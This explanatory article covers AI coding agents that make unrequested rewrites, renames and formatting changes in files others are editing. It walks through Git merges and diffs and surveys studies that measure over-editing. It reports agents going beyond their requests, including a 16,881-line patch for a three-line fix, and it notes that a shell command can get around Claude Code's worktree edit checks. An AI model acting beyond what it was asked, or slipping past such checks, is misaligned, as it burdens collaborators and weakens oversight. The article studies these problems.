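# Unrelated rewrites and formatting changes by AI coding agents in files that others are editing

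## How agents and colleagues come to edit the same code

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read, edit and run code over many steps to carry out a request. A developer types the request in ordinary language, often for something small, such as fixing a bug or correcting a message. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot all work this way. Sometimes the agent does the small job but also reformats the file, renames variables or reorganizes code that already worked. A developer working alone may not mind. When several developers share the code, some of them may have unfinished edits to the same files, and the agent's extra changes can conflict with those edits when a smaller change would not have.

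A very small program is enough to show how. The file `invoice.py` holds one Python function, which adds up the prices of the items on an invoice and then applies a rate, such as a sales tax:

```python
def total(items, rate):
    s = 0
    for i in items[1:]:
        s += i.price
    s = s * (1 + rate)
    return s
```

The function has a bug on line 3, where the loop skips the first item. Python counts list positions from 0, so `items[1:]` starts at the second item. With a rate of 0.2, three items at 10, 20 and 30 should come to 72, but the function returns 60. A developer asks an agent to fix the bug, which requires changing only line 3.

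Meanwhile a colleague, Ana, is editing the same file. She wants totals rounded to two decimal places, so she has changed line 6 in her copy from `return s` to `return round(s, 2)`. Her colleagues do not have that change yet.

### The model and the harness

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, supplies its tools, applies its edits and runs its commands. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness.

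*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the model and the harness work together in OpenAI's Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt with the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints a file's contents. The harness runs any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model produces a final message and control returns to the user.

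Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists typical steps for a request to fix failing tests: run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The last step checks what the program does, so a test that requires 72 for the invoice above will pass on any version of `invoice.py` that returns 72, whether the agent changed one line or all six.

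The agent's final message is also a weak check on what it changed. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, and that the message ending its turn mostly signals that the work is over. "I fixed the loop that skipped the first item" would be true of either a one-line fix or a rewrite, so somebody has to look at the files to find out which happened.

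### Commits, branches and merges

Developers who share code usually keep it in a version-control system, most commonly Git. In Git's glossary, a commit is a single point in the project's history. Each commit records the state of the project's files, an author, a date and a link to the commit or commits before it. A branch is a line of development, in effect a chain of commits that can grow without affecting other branches. The working tree is the set of files on disk that people and agents edit. A working tree with uncommitted changes is "dirty" in Git's terminology.

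Ana has committed her rounding change to a branch of her own. The project's main branch still ends in `return s`.

Merging brings the contents of one branch into another. Git finds what changed on each side since the branches diverged and combines the changes. According to Git's manual for the merge command, if only one side changed an area of a file, Git keeps that side's change as is. If both sides changed the same area, a person has to resolve the conflict because Git has no basis for choosing between them.

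On GitHub, a merge normally goes through a pull request, a proposal to merge one branch into another that colleagues can discuss first. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the usual stages as creating a branch, committing changes to it, opening the pull request, discussing and revising the changes, and merging. Reviewers comment on individual lines of a diff, and automated checks such as tests run on the proposed code. GitHub also gives as a reason for using pull requests that they leave a reviewable history of what changed and why.

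A diff lists the differences between two versions of a file. According to Git's glossary, Git stores states rather than changes. When a reviewer opens a pull request, a program compares the old text with the new and infers what was edited.

According to GNU's documentation, its `diff` program, a standard tool for comparing files, looks for runs of lines that are the same in both files. Programmers call each group of differing lines between those runs a hunk. There is usually more than one way to match the lines. In GNU's example, one file contains the lines a, b, c and the other contains c, b, a. The program can report different deletions and insertions, all of them correct, depending on which line it treats as common to both files. It is designed to keep hunks small, but it takes shortcuts for speed and does not always find the smallest ones.

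A diff program relies on matching the lines that an edit leaves unchanged. If an agent changes one line in a file of six, five lines still match and the hunk contains exactly the edit. If it changes nearly every line, the program has little left to match. According to GNU, two entirely different files produce a single hunk containing every line of both. Such a diff doesn't separate the change somebody asked for from the changes that came with it.

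### Two fixes for one bug

Here is the fix that the request called for, as a diff:

```diff
--- a/invoice.py
+++ b/invoice.py
@@ -1,6 +1,6 @@
 def total(items, rate):
     s = 0
-    for i in items[1:]:
+    for i in items:
         s += i.price
     s = s * (1 + rate)
     return s
```

GNU calls this layout the unified format. The numbers between the `@@` marks show that this hunk covers six lines starting at line 1 in both the old file and the new one. A minus sign marks a line that exists only in the old version, and a plus sign marks a line that exists only in the new one. The other lines are unchanged and show where the edit sits. A reviewer can check this fix in a few seconds because it only removes `[1:]`.

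Now suppose that the agent, while it was in the file, also gave the variables longer names, collapsed the loop into a single expression and switched the indentation from four spaces to two:

```diff
--- a/invoice.py
+++ b/invoice.py
@@ -1,6 +1,3 @@
 def total(items, rate):
-    s = 0
-    for i in items[1:]:
-        s += i.price
-    s = s * (1 + rate)
-    return s
+  subtotal = sum(item.price for item in items)
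+  return subtotal * (1 + rate)
```

This version also fixes the bug, and the example invoice comes to 72 with either fix. The rewrite is decent code on its own. It is shorter, `subtotal` is a more informative name than `s`, and many Python programmers would have written the function this way, though the narrower indentation is harder to justify. But five of the six original lines are gone, so the reviewer has to find the removal of `[1:]` among the other changes and also confirm that the new expression adds up the same prices and applies the rate in the same way.

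### Where the edits meet

How much this affects Ana depends on whether she and the agent work on parallel branches or share one copy of the files. Parallel branches stay separate until somebody merges them, while edits to a shared copy take effect immediately.

Copilot offers both arrangements. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that works in a temporary environment on GitHub's servers, makes its changes on a branch and can then open a pull request. It can open only one pull request per task, so if it tidies the file while fixing the loop, reviewers receive both changes in the same pull request. GitHub contrasts this with Copilot's "agent mode", which runs in the developer's editor and directly changes files on the developer's machine.

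Parallel branches do not require a remote server. Git can create a worktree, a second working directory that has its own files and branch but shares the project's history. Anthropic offers worktrees as a way to run several Claude Code agents at once, each editing its own copy of the files. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code blocks an agent in a worktree from using its editing tools on the developer's main copy, although a shell command such as `cp` can still get past those checks.

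The copy's starting contents matter more for Ana. By default, a new worktree starts from the project's default branch on the remote server, usually the main branch. Ana's rounding change is not on that branch, so the agent reads a version of `invoice.py` that still ends in `return s`. The copy may also be slightly out of date, because Anthropic's tool fetches the default branch again only if nobody has fetched the repository in the past 24 hours. A developer can start the worktree from their own current commit or from a particular pull request, but either choice helps with Ana's work only if the developer already knows that it exists and is relevant. The agent can run Git commands and could in principle look for other people's branches, but the state that Anthropic lists as available to it is the current branch, the uncommitted changes and the recent commits.

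Anthropic recommends worktrees so that parallel edits do not conflict. Worktrees keep edits separate while the agents work, but conflicts can still arise when their branches are merged. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, found that 79.4% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests were open at the same time as another agent-written one in the same repository.

When a developer and an agent share a working copy, they edit the same `invoice.py` with no merge step, and whichever of them saves last determines what is on disk. Edits meet even sooner in a live collaborative document, because each person's typing reaches everyone else's screen within moments. In either case, Ana's edit to line 6 could arrive after the agent has read the file and before it writes its own version back. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's harness adds a note to the model's prompt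 when a file the agent read earlier has changed on disk, which partly addresses the problem. If Ana hasn't committed her edit, the file on disk may be the only copy, whereas a commit on a branch would be safe whatever the agent did.

### What the rewrite costs

The rewrite can cost Ana and her colleagues something in three ways: merge conflicts, broken merges and hidden history.

A merge conflict is the most visible consequence. If the agent made only the one-line fix, it changed line 3 and Ana changed line 6, with two untouched lines between them, and Git merges the edits automatically. If the agent rewrote the function, it changed line 6 too, so Git reports a conflict and somebody has to work out that the line should now read `return round(subtotal * (1 + rate), 2)`. That takes a minute here, but in a function of two hundred lines where Ana had made a dozen small edits, it could take much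 of an afternoon.

A broken merge is harder to notice than a conflict because Git reports success. The two sets of changes do not overlap as text, but the combined program fails. Xu and colleagues describe an example in which one pull request adds a required parameter to a function and another adds a call to that function without the parameter. Each pull request is correct on its own. In the invoice project, suppose the agent had also renamed `total` to `invoice_total` and updated every file that used it. If Ana's branch contained a new file that imports `total`, the agent could not have updated that file because it was not in the agent's copy. The branches would merge without a conflict, but the new file would fail to load.

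People may not notice for years that a rewrite has hidden a line's history. Git's blame view shows the last commit that changed each line of a file. Suppose a developer wrote `s = s * (1 + rate)` long ago and explained in the commit message why the company applies tax to the whole sum instead of each item. Blame still leads to that explanation after the one-line fix, but after the rewrite it leads to a commit about a skipped first item.

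## When a change is unrelated to the request

The longer fix to `invoice.py` included the change the developer asked for, along with several others. A change is unrelated if nobody asked for it, the requested work doesn't need it, and the project's own rules don't require it.

"Asked for" covers everything the developer has told the agent, including later messages and standing instructions. A change is needed if, without it, the requested result would be missing or the program would break. The project's rules are those it has adopted, such as a written style guide or an automated check that rejects badly formatted code. A general preference for short functions doesn't count, even if many Python programmers share it.

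In the longer fix, the developer asked only for the removal of `[1:]`. The new variable names, the narrower indentation and the replacement of the loop with `sum` are all unrelated, because the developer could undo any of them and still have a working fix. They are hard to separate from the fix, though, because the line `subtotal = sum(item.price for item in items)` contains all of these changes as well as the fix. A reviewer can't keep only the fix by accepting some lines of the diff and rejecting others.

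The closest published definition comes from *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which examined patches that agents wrote to resolve reported issues. It focuses on refactoring, meaning changes to how code is organized that don't change what it does, that is "neither explicitly requested nor implicitly required by the issue itself". This definition covers the first two questions but not the project's rules. In one example, an issue called for removing three lines of dead code, and the agent produced 16,881 lines of structural changes across 89 files. That case is easy to classify, but smaller ones are harder. When two language models judged refactorings in nearly the same set of patches, one found something unnecessary or unsafe in 71% of the patches and the other in 50%.

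### What a change does to the program

Whether a change is unrelated is separate from what it does to the program. It may alter only the layout, it may reorganize the code and leave its behaviour alone, or it may alter the behaviour. Each kind can be part of the job or not:

| Effect | Part of the job | Unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layout only | Indenting lines that now sit inside an `if` | Switching a file from four spaces to two |
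| Structure changed, behaviour kept | Splitting a function so that a requested feature can call half of it | Renaming `s` to `subtotal` |
| Behaviour changed | Removing `[1:]` | Rounding the total when nobody asked for it |

Changes in the first row are often called formatting churn. Murphy-Hill, Parnin and Black (2009), in *How We Refactor, and How We Know It*, used a similar split to sort 40 commits from the Eclipse programming environment by hand. They separated commits that changed only whitespace or comments, those that only refactored, those that changed behaviour without refactoring, and those that both refactored and changed behaviour. They conceded that the sorting was partly subjective. A developer who deletes code she knows can never run may call it refactoring, while an outsider may think she has removed a feature.

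The classification has to depend on what a change does, whatever its author intended. In Python, indentation determines which lines belong to a loop. If an agent indents line 5 of the corrected `invoice.py`, `s = s * (1 + rate)`, by four more spaces, Python applies the tax again after every item and the example invoice comes to 82.08 instead of 72. The switch from a loop to `sum` can also change the result, even though it looks like pure restructuring. Since version 3.12, Python's `sum` has added floating-point numbers more accurately than a plain loop does, so ten items at 0.1 add up to 1.0 with `sum` and 0.9999999999999999 in the loop. The difference probably doesn't matter on an invoice, but it could make a strict test fail.

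Sometimes a failed refactoring is much easier to notice. In a Java example from Tian and colleagues, an agent added a parameter to an existing method when it should have kept that method and written a second one. The class had to provide the original method, so the code no longer compiled.

Some extra changes are meant to alter behaviour. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes an agent asked to make a table-writing class in the astronomy library astropy accept one more argument, `header_rows`. During planning, an AI reviewer asked what would happen if the user called `read()` separately. The agent then added a `read()` method and removed an existing class variable. *Adversarial Review* classes both changes as outside the issue, and the patch failed the benchmark's hidden tests. A 24-line patch that only passed the new argument through had succeeded.

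### Tangled, non-essential and interleaved changes

Researchers were classifying changes like these long before AI agents made them. In *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* (2013), Herzig and Zeller used "tangled change" for a commit that combines separate tasks, such as a bug fix, a new feature and some code cleanup. They found that between 7% and 20% of bug-fixing commits in five Java projects were tangled.

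A commit can be tangled without containing an unrelated change. If a developer asks an agent for two fixes and the agent commits them together, the commit is tangled even though the developer asked for both. An agent that puts unrequested renames in a separate commit avoids tangling, but the renames are still unrelated to the request.

Herzig and Zeller treated their figures as lower bounds because they could not classify most of the commits they read. Of 7,202 commits linked to an issue report, they marked 564 as tangled and 419 as single-purpose, which left about 86% undecided. They were outsiders to the projects and classified a commit only when they had no doubt. They also point out that no program can decide in general whether two changes are unrelated, since it would have to predict whether a given change has any effect on a given problem.

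Kawrykow and Robillard (2011), in *Non-Essential Changes in Version Histories*, use the narrower term "non-essential" for cosmetic edits that generally preserve behaviour and reveal little about what the developer was working on. Their examples include renamed local variables, redundant keywords, and the edits that a rename forces wherever the old name appeared. They examined more than 24,000 sets of committed changes from seven Java projects, leaving out whitespace and comments. Across all the projects, 9% of updates to methods consisted only of non-essential edits, and the share in individual projects ranged from 2.6% to 15.5%.

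A non-essential change can still be related to the request. In one commit to the media-sharing program Azureus, a developer renamed a single class, which affected over 700 lines in 77 methods. Kawrykow and Robillard count the rename itself as essential and the resulting updates elsewhere as non-essential. By the three questions above, if somebody asked for the rename, the updates are part of the job, because the program won't compile without them. An unrequested feature is essential in Kawrykow and Robillard's sense but unrelated to the request.

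A third distinction is when people refactor. In *Refactoring Tools*, Murphy-Hill and Black (2008) call it "floss refactoring" when programmers restructure code often, in between other changes, and "root canal refactoring" when they set aside a long period to do little else but restructure. In the later Eclipse study, Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated that about 30% of commits showed floss refactoring and 3% root canal refactoring, based on only those 40 commits. An agent that tidies a file while fixing a bug is also mixing refactoring with other work. The refactoring may still be related to the fix, since programmers often restructure code to prepare it for the change they came to make.

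### Hard cases

Suppose a developer asks the agent to make `total` return zero when `items` is `None`, Python's value for "nothing here". The loop bug is already fixed, and the agent wraps the loop in an `if`:

```diff
 def total(items, rate):
     s = 0
-    for i in items:
-        s += i.price
+    if items is not None:
+        for i in items:
+            s += i.price
     s = s * (1 + rate)
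     return s
```

Both lines of the loop show up as changed, although only their indentation is different. The new indentation is part of the task, because Python would reject the `if` without it. In Java or JavaScript, braces mark the block, so the program would run with the old indentation, and whether the change belongs would usually depend on the project's style rules. The agent could also have put `if items is None: return 0` at the top and left the loop unchanged. The longer edit may be over-editing (changing more existing code than the task requires), but every line of it serves the request.

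Some projects have a commit hook, a script that Git runs when somebody makes a commit. If the hook reformats every file in the commit, a one-line fix to a badly formatted file can change four hundred lines. This formatting isn't unrelated, because the project's rules require it, although it could cause as many merge conflicts as unrelated formatting for someone else editing the file. Formatting is unrelated if the agent decides by itself to run a formatter that the project doesn't use, or runs the project's formatter on files that the task doesn't involve.

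A new test that nobody asked for is also unrelated, unless the project requires tests with every fix. Many reviewers would still be glad to have it, and a test in a new file leaves Ana's lines alone. Human developers also include many changes in bug-fixing commits that aren't part of the fix. For *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020), four people labelled each line of such commits, and at least three had to agree. An estimated 17% to 32% of all changes fixed the bug. Among changes to production code, the share was 66% to 87%, so much of the remainder must have been in other files, such as tests and documentation.

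The wording of the request matters more when the agent finds a second bug nearby. Suppose line 5 of the original `invoice.py` had subtracted the tax, using `1 - rate` instead of `1 + rate`. If the developer wrote "the loop skips the first item", changing line 3 is enough, and correcting line 5 is unrelated to the request. If the developer wrote "this invoice should come to 72", fixing only the loop gives 48, so the agent has to correct both lines.

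Neither the distance between two edits nor a dependency between them is enough to show whether they are related. *Atomizer* (2026) discusses a commit to the project shadow-maint that removed a `const` from a type and replaced a call to `getspnam` with `getpwnam`. The two changes were closely linked, but each had its own reason. Conversely, *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (2025) describes three edits to a test in the search engine Elasticsearch, which create an index, query it and delete it. The edits have no obvious dependency on one another in the code, but together they move the test to a different index.

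Renaming is harder to classify when the old name has become false. If the function is called `total_with_tax` and the developer asks the agent to take the tax out, the program would still run under the old name, but a colleague who reads a call to the function would assume that the result includes tax. The job arguably isn't finished until the name is right. Herzig and Zeller similarly treat renaming a method as part of a bug fix if its misleading name caused the bug. The updates to its callers then belong to the fix as well. Renaming `s` to `subtotal` isn't part of the request, because `s` was never misleading. Many names fall between these cases, and whether renaming them is part of the request depends on whether the requester would have considered the work complete without it.

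Automated tests are little help in judging changes to names, and they miss some of the behaviour that developers care about. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) undid changes one block at a time and reran the tests. By that check, 33% of the code blocks in human developers' own patches were unneeded. Goel et al. therefore treat such a count as an upper limit on the number of blocks that are really unneeded.

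The three questions rule out very few changes when the request is only "clean this up." The developer has asked for changes to layout and structure without saying which ones, and people disagree about what counts as cleaner. Murphy-Hill and Black give the example of a temporary variable that holds the number 128. Replacing the variable with the number is a refactoring, and so is putting the variable back. Which version is better depends on what the programmer plans to do next.

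Even so, programmers normally understand cleaning up to leave behaviour unchanged, so if the agent also makes the code round the totals, that change is unrelated. What "this" refers to is less certain. If the developer had selected one function in the editor, the request probably didn't extend to the rest of the file, but if the developer typed the request with the whole file open, the agent can only guess or ask.

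## How much agents change beyond the request

Studies of over-editing differ mainly in what they compare an agent's patch with. Some researchers plant a bug in working code, so that they know the smallest possible fix, and find that models often change much more than that. Others give agents real issues and compare their patches with developers' patches, and agents do better in these comparisons. In the largest one, agents' code was about as necessary as developers' code, and in an earlier one, agents refactored less often than developers did.

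### Bugs with a known smallest fix

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted bugs in 400 Python functions from BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming tasks with correct solutions and tests. They introduced one or two small errors into each solution, chosen from a fixed list that includes replacing `<=` with `<` and shifting a list slice by one. They kept a function only if the change made its tests fail. The functions average about ten executable lines. Reversing the errors never changes more than two lines, and in half of the functions it changes only one token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark).

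To compare two versions of a function, Zhu and colleagues count the smallest number of tokens that somebody would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other (the Levenshtein distance). Dividing by the token count of the longer version gives a distance *d* between 0 and 1. The excess edit distance is then:

```
excess = d(model's version, buggy version) - d(smallest fix, buggy version)
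```

An excess of zero means the model changed no more than the smallest fix. In `invoice.py`, the buggy body of `total` has 28 tokens, and the one-line fix deletes four of them (`[`, `1`, `:` and `]`), so its distance is 4/28. The rewrite with `sum` takes 21 token edits, so its excess is 21/28 − 4/28, or about 0.61.

Zhu and colleagues gave 20 models a function with a planted bug that could be fixed by correcting one line, and ran each model five times. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, which validated the input, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

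Across all 400 functions and 50 combinations of model and settings, the average excess was 0.195, which is roughly an extra fifth of the function. Zhu and colleagues calculated it only for repairs that passed the tests. Averages for individual models ranged from 0.06 to 0.44:

| Model | Excess with little or no reasoning | Excess with reasoning | Repairs that passed (without / with) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
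| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.079 | 0.060 | 90% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.070 | 0.075 | 92% / 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.129 | 0.145 | 86% / 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.275 | 0.265 | 78% / 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 81% / 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.327 | 0.394 | 77% / 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0.397 | 0.438 | 74% / 71% |

Reasoning, where the model works through the problem in text before answering, made little difference for most of these models, though GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 edited more with it. Larger models didn't reliably over-edit less either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, bigger models generally fixed more bugs, but the average excess rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Over-editing also didn't fall steadily from one OpenAI model to the next. Without much reasoning, the average excess was 0.310 for GPT-4.1, 0.397 for the later GPT-5 and 0.299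 for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 figure is still about four times that of Claude Opus 4.7.

Over-editing also varied with the kind of bug. Slice errors like the one in `invoice.py` led to the most, with an average excess of 0.353, followed by list indexing errors at 0.244. Slice errors were also the easiest of the listed types to fix, with 87% of repairs passing, so difficulty doesn't explain the extra rewriting. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a one-token bug can look like a sign of a larger problem, such as a missing input check. These figures come from an expanded set of 2,000 buggy functions. The original 400 contained only three slice errors, so the 0.353 figure may still depend on a few distinct functions.

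The excess was also unevenly distributed in the expanded set. Five models produced 8,195 passing repairs for the set. About a third were no larger than the known fix, and half had an excess of 0.1 or less. But 530 had an excess of at least 0.5, and GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of those. Nearly two thirds of the 530 added broad checks or fallbacks, and a similar share solved the task from scratch instead of patching the existing code. About a third of the 530 changed what the function returned or did. In one case, the correct program wrote its measurements as one record per line, but GPT-5.5's version wrote a single JSON array. The tests passed, but a colleague's script that reads the file line by line would probably have stopped working.

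A large excess could also mean that the model found a different fix that was just as good. To check, one person examined 100 passing repairs with a high excess and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternatives and 4 were unclear. In a separate test, three experienced developers compared pairs of passing repairs without knowing which model wrote them. In 95% of the cases where they had a preference, most of them found the repair with the lower excess easier to review. The developers knew the researchers, but they agreed strongly enough that the measure seems to reflect something reviewers care about.

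The experiment may still overstate how much agents change beyond the request in ordinary work. The prompt ended "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function," and a model could take "complete" as a request to add code. When Zhu and colleagues also asked the models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess fell to 0.131. Each model also had to write out the entire function, without a surrounding repository or a tool for editing a single line.

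Asking for small edits doesn't solve the problem. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) told nine models to repair 5,751 programs, each with up to four one-line bugs, using minimal edits. Its precision score is the share of edited lines that the fixes needed. A model that edits ten lines to repair two one-line bugs scores 20% in the basic version, but the published scores also credit up to two more lines per bug if the model's fix depends on them. GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both passed the tests on 76% of the programs, but their precision was 40% and 72% respectively, so the pass rate is a poor guide to how much a model rewrote. The scores would be somewhat higher if the benchmark included the 1,838 easier programs it left out, which at least seven of the nine models repaired perfectly. Claude Code, which could run the tests and try again, still reached a precision of only about 50%.

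### Agents and developers on the same issues

Most agents work on whole repositories, where nobody knows the smallest fix in advance, so researchers usually compare an agent's patch with the developer's patch for the same issue. The issues often come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared the successful patches of 28 systems on that benchmark with the developers' patches. The median system made 122% more changes than the developers.

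Goel and colleagues found a similar ratio and then examined the extra lines. They used GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, with 18 models. The 7,660 patches they studied all passed the tests for their tasks. Of these, 6,728 were for SWE-bench Verified and 932 were for DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks in five programming languages.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. Outside test files the ratio was 1.09, and for code alone it was 0.86, so most of the apparent excess comes from tests. The 2.33 ratio is also a little unfair to the agents, because it counts their code, tests and documentation but leaves out the developers' tests, which the benchmark keeps in a separate patch.

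The added tests were often useful. They caught 68% of the small bugs that Goel and colleagues planted in the patched code, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files.

Size alone doesn't show whether the remaining changes were needed. To find out, Goel and colleagues undid each block of neighbouring changed lines on its own, reran the task's tests and counted the block as needed if they failed. A patch's necessity precision is the share of its blocks that pass this check:

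```
necessity precision = needed blocks / all blocks
```

The paper illustrates necessity precision with a function, `parse_date`, that should return `None` for an empty string but raises an error. A hypothetical agent fixes the bug, but also adds a type check and a debugging message and renames a variable. Only undoing the fix makes the test fail, so one of the four changed blocks is needed and the necessity precision is 0.25.

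A patch scores 1 if removing any one of its blocks would make a test fail. Goel and colleagues call such a patch 1-minimal, which is a weaker condition than being the smallest possible patch. A different fix might be shorter, or two blocks might be removable together but not separately. Suppose an agent unnecessarily renames `total` to `invoice_total` and updates the one place that calls it. Reverting either block alone breaks the program, so both count as needed, even though reverting both would work.

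On SWE-bench Verified, the average necessity precision of code was slightly higher for agents (0.887) than for developers (0.864). The developers' average is high even though a third of all the blocks they wrote weren't needed to pass the tests, because it gives every patch equal weight. Many patches have only one block, and the unneeded blocks are concentrated in the longer patches.

The agents' small lead depends on what counts as needed. A project's tests rarely cover everything a good fix should do, so Goel and colleagues had a language model write short scripts to test each apparently unneeded block. They ran the scripts on the agent's patch, on the same patch without the block, and on the developer's patch. In this check, a block also counts as needed if removing it would make the program behave less like the developer's version. The developers' average rose to 0.970 and the agents'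 to 0.925, so the agents went from 2.3 percentage points ahead to 4.5 points behind.

That check favours developers, because any behaviour a developer added automatically matches the developer's patch. When Goel and colleagues counted every block that changed behaviour as needed, the agents came out 0.8 points ahead. The safest reading is that agents and developers write similar shares of code that the tests don't need, but agents' additions more often do something the developer didn't choose. For 45% of the agents' apparently unneeded blocks that the scripts exercised, the developer's patch behaved like the version without the block.

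Agents wrote 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks while making the fix. Only 154 came from steps where the agent was exploring the code, reproducing the bug or trying out an idea, so the unneeded code was rarely left over from debugging. About 18% of all the agents' code blocks fell outside every function that the developer's patch touched. Some of those blocks may belong to a reasonable alternative fix, but a colleague who knew the issue might not expect changes there.

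Models differed more from one another than agents differed from developers on average. Judged by the tests alone, 11 of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers on SWE-bench Verified, and three left significantly more, all versions of Google's Gemini Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 solved nearly the same share of tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task, compared with 0.34 for Claude.

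The results look less favourable on longer tasks. On DeepSWE, which mostly asks for new features, code made up 58% of the extra edits (unneeded blocks plus all changes to tests), compared with 21% on SWE-bench Verified. Average necessity precision on DeepSWE was 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers. Models that solved more DeepSWE tasks tended to leave more unneeded code, but this wasn't the case on SWE-bench Verified. Tests for a large feature probably miss more of what the feature should do, so some of the code counted as unneeded may be useful.

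### Why the results seem to disagree

Zhu and colleagues conclude that over-editing is widespread, whereas Goel and colleagues find that agents' code is about as necessary as developers'. Part of the explanation is that their measures can give opposite verdicts on the same edit. Here are three ways to fix `invoice.py`, scored by hand:

| Fix | Lines removed plus lines added | Excess edit distance | Necessity precision |
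| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove `[1:]` | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove `[1:]` and switch to two-space indentation | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Rewrite the function with `sum` | 7 | 0.61 | 1 |

The rewrite has a large excess because it changes most of the function's tokens. It still gets perfect necessity precision because its changes form one contiguous block. Reverting that block brings back the bug, so the test fails and the whole block counts as needed. The measure can detect an unneeded edit elsewhere in the file, but it can't separate a fix from the tidying around it.

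Any patch with a single block of code scores 1 as long as it solves the task. On SWE-bench Verified, half of the developers' patches and 62% of Claude Sonnet 5's were of this kind. Among patches with at least two blocks, the average score was 0.729 for developers and about 0.75 for agents. Excluding single-block patches hardly changes the comparison between developers and agents, but the level of unneeded code is much higher than in the headline figures.

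The studies also measure agents against different standards. Zhu and colleagues compare a model's repair with the smallest possible one, which developers don't usually write either. An agent could therefore over-edit a great deal by that standard and still resemble a developer. The distance from the smallest fix is more relevant to Ana, because she gets the same merge conflict whether or not a human would have made the same changes.

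No model appears in the main results of both studies, which makes the results even harder to reconcile. The newest models that Zhu and colleagues tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, while Goel and colleagues tested later ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Over-editing may have declined between those generations, but comparing the two studies can't establish this because they also used different tasks, tools and measures. Goel and colleagues point out that models may have seen SWE-bench Verified during training. If so, their patches could resemble the developers' patches more than they would on new issues.

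### Refactoring while fixing something else

Tian and colleagues looked for one type of extra change, refactoring, in patches for 128 Java issues. They first checked that none of the issues was mainly a request for refactoring. They then ran RefactoringMiner, a program that recognizes more than 100 kinds of restructuring, on 3,691 patches from agents and 128 from developers. It found at least one refactoring in 21.43% of the agents' patches and 36.72% of the developers'. Developers' patches averaged 1.75 refactorings each, compared with 0.66 for agents' patches.

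In comparisons of agents' patches with developers' patches, only the agent refactored in 10.65% of cases, and only the developer did in 25.52%. The agents most often moved part of an expression into a new variable, while developers most often moved part of a method into a new method. The agents used 73 types of refactoring and the developers 46, but there were almost 29 times as many agent patches, so that difference may not mean much.

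The figures measure how often people and agents mix refactoring with other work, not how often they make unrelated changes. For example, RefactoringMiner counts adding a parameter to a method as a refactoring, even though a new feature may need that parameter. The 36.72% is therefore not a rate of unrelated changes by humans, and the lower figure for agents doesn't show that they are more disciplined.

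The models, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also old for coding agents, and many of their patches didn't solve the issue. The share of patches containing refactoring varied considerably with the harness. It was 25.85% for SWE-agent and 14.68% for OpenHands. Goel and colleagues saw much less variation when they moved some newer models from Copilot CLI to other harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, switching to Claude Code changed necessity precision by at most 0.016 for any of three models.

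Averages like these reveal little about the rare patch that goes badly wrong. The 16,881-line answer to a three-line request was a pull request to balatro-rs, an open-source project. The project's developers compared its effect to a buffer overflow, an often serious security bug. In another project, celestia-core, an unreliable test needed a longer timeout, but the agent added so much defensive code that a developer replied, "Please limit the changes to absolute minimum."

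Tian and colleagues collected these two cases from GitHub separately from their main data, so the cases don't show how often this happens. In the main data, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro twice rolled the Java library jackson-databind back to an earlier version while trying to fix an issue, changing 476 files in one patch and 111 in the other. Tian and colleagues left out both patches because including them would have distorted the averages. That is reasonable for a study of refactoring, but one such patch could cause more trouble for people sharing a repository than a hundred renamed variables.

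### Code that another model wrote

Colleagues may use different agents on the same files, so an agent often edits code that another model wrote. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) tested whether this leads to larger edits. They collected functions from pull requests to Rust projects and had five models write their own versions without copying the original. Each model then applied the pull request's change to every version, including its own.

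The four open-weight models tended to make smaller edits to their own code than to code written by the other models. Edits to a model's own code were smaller on average in 14 of the 16 model pairings, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of those. For example, while editing a function written by Qwen3.5, Olmo3 7B also renamed a variable from `tmp_dir` to `td`. The fifth model, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, showed no clear preference for its own code.

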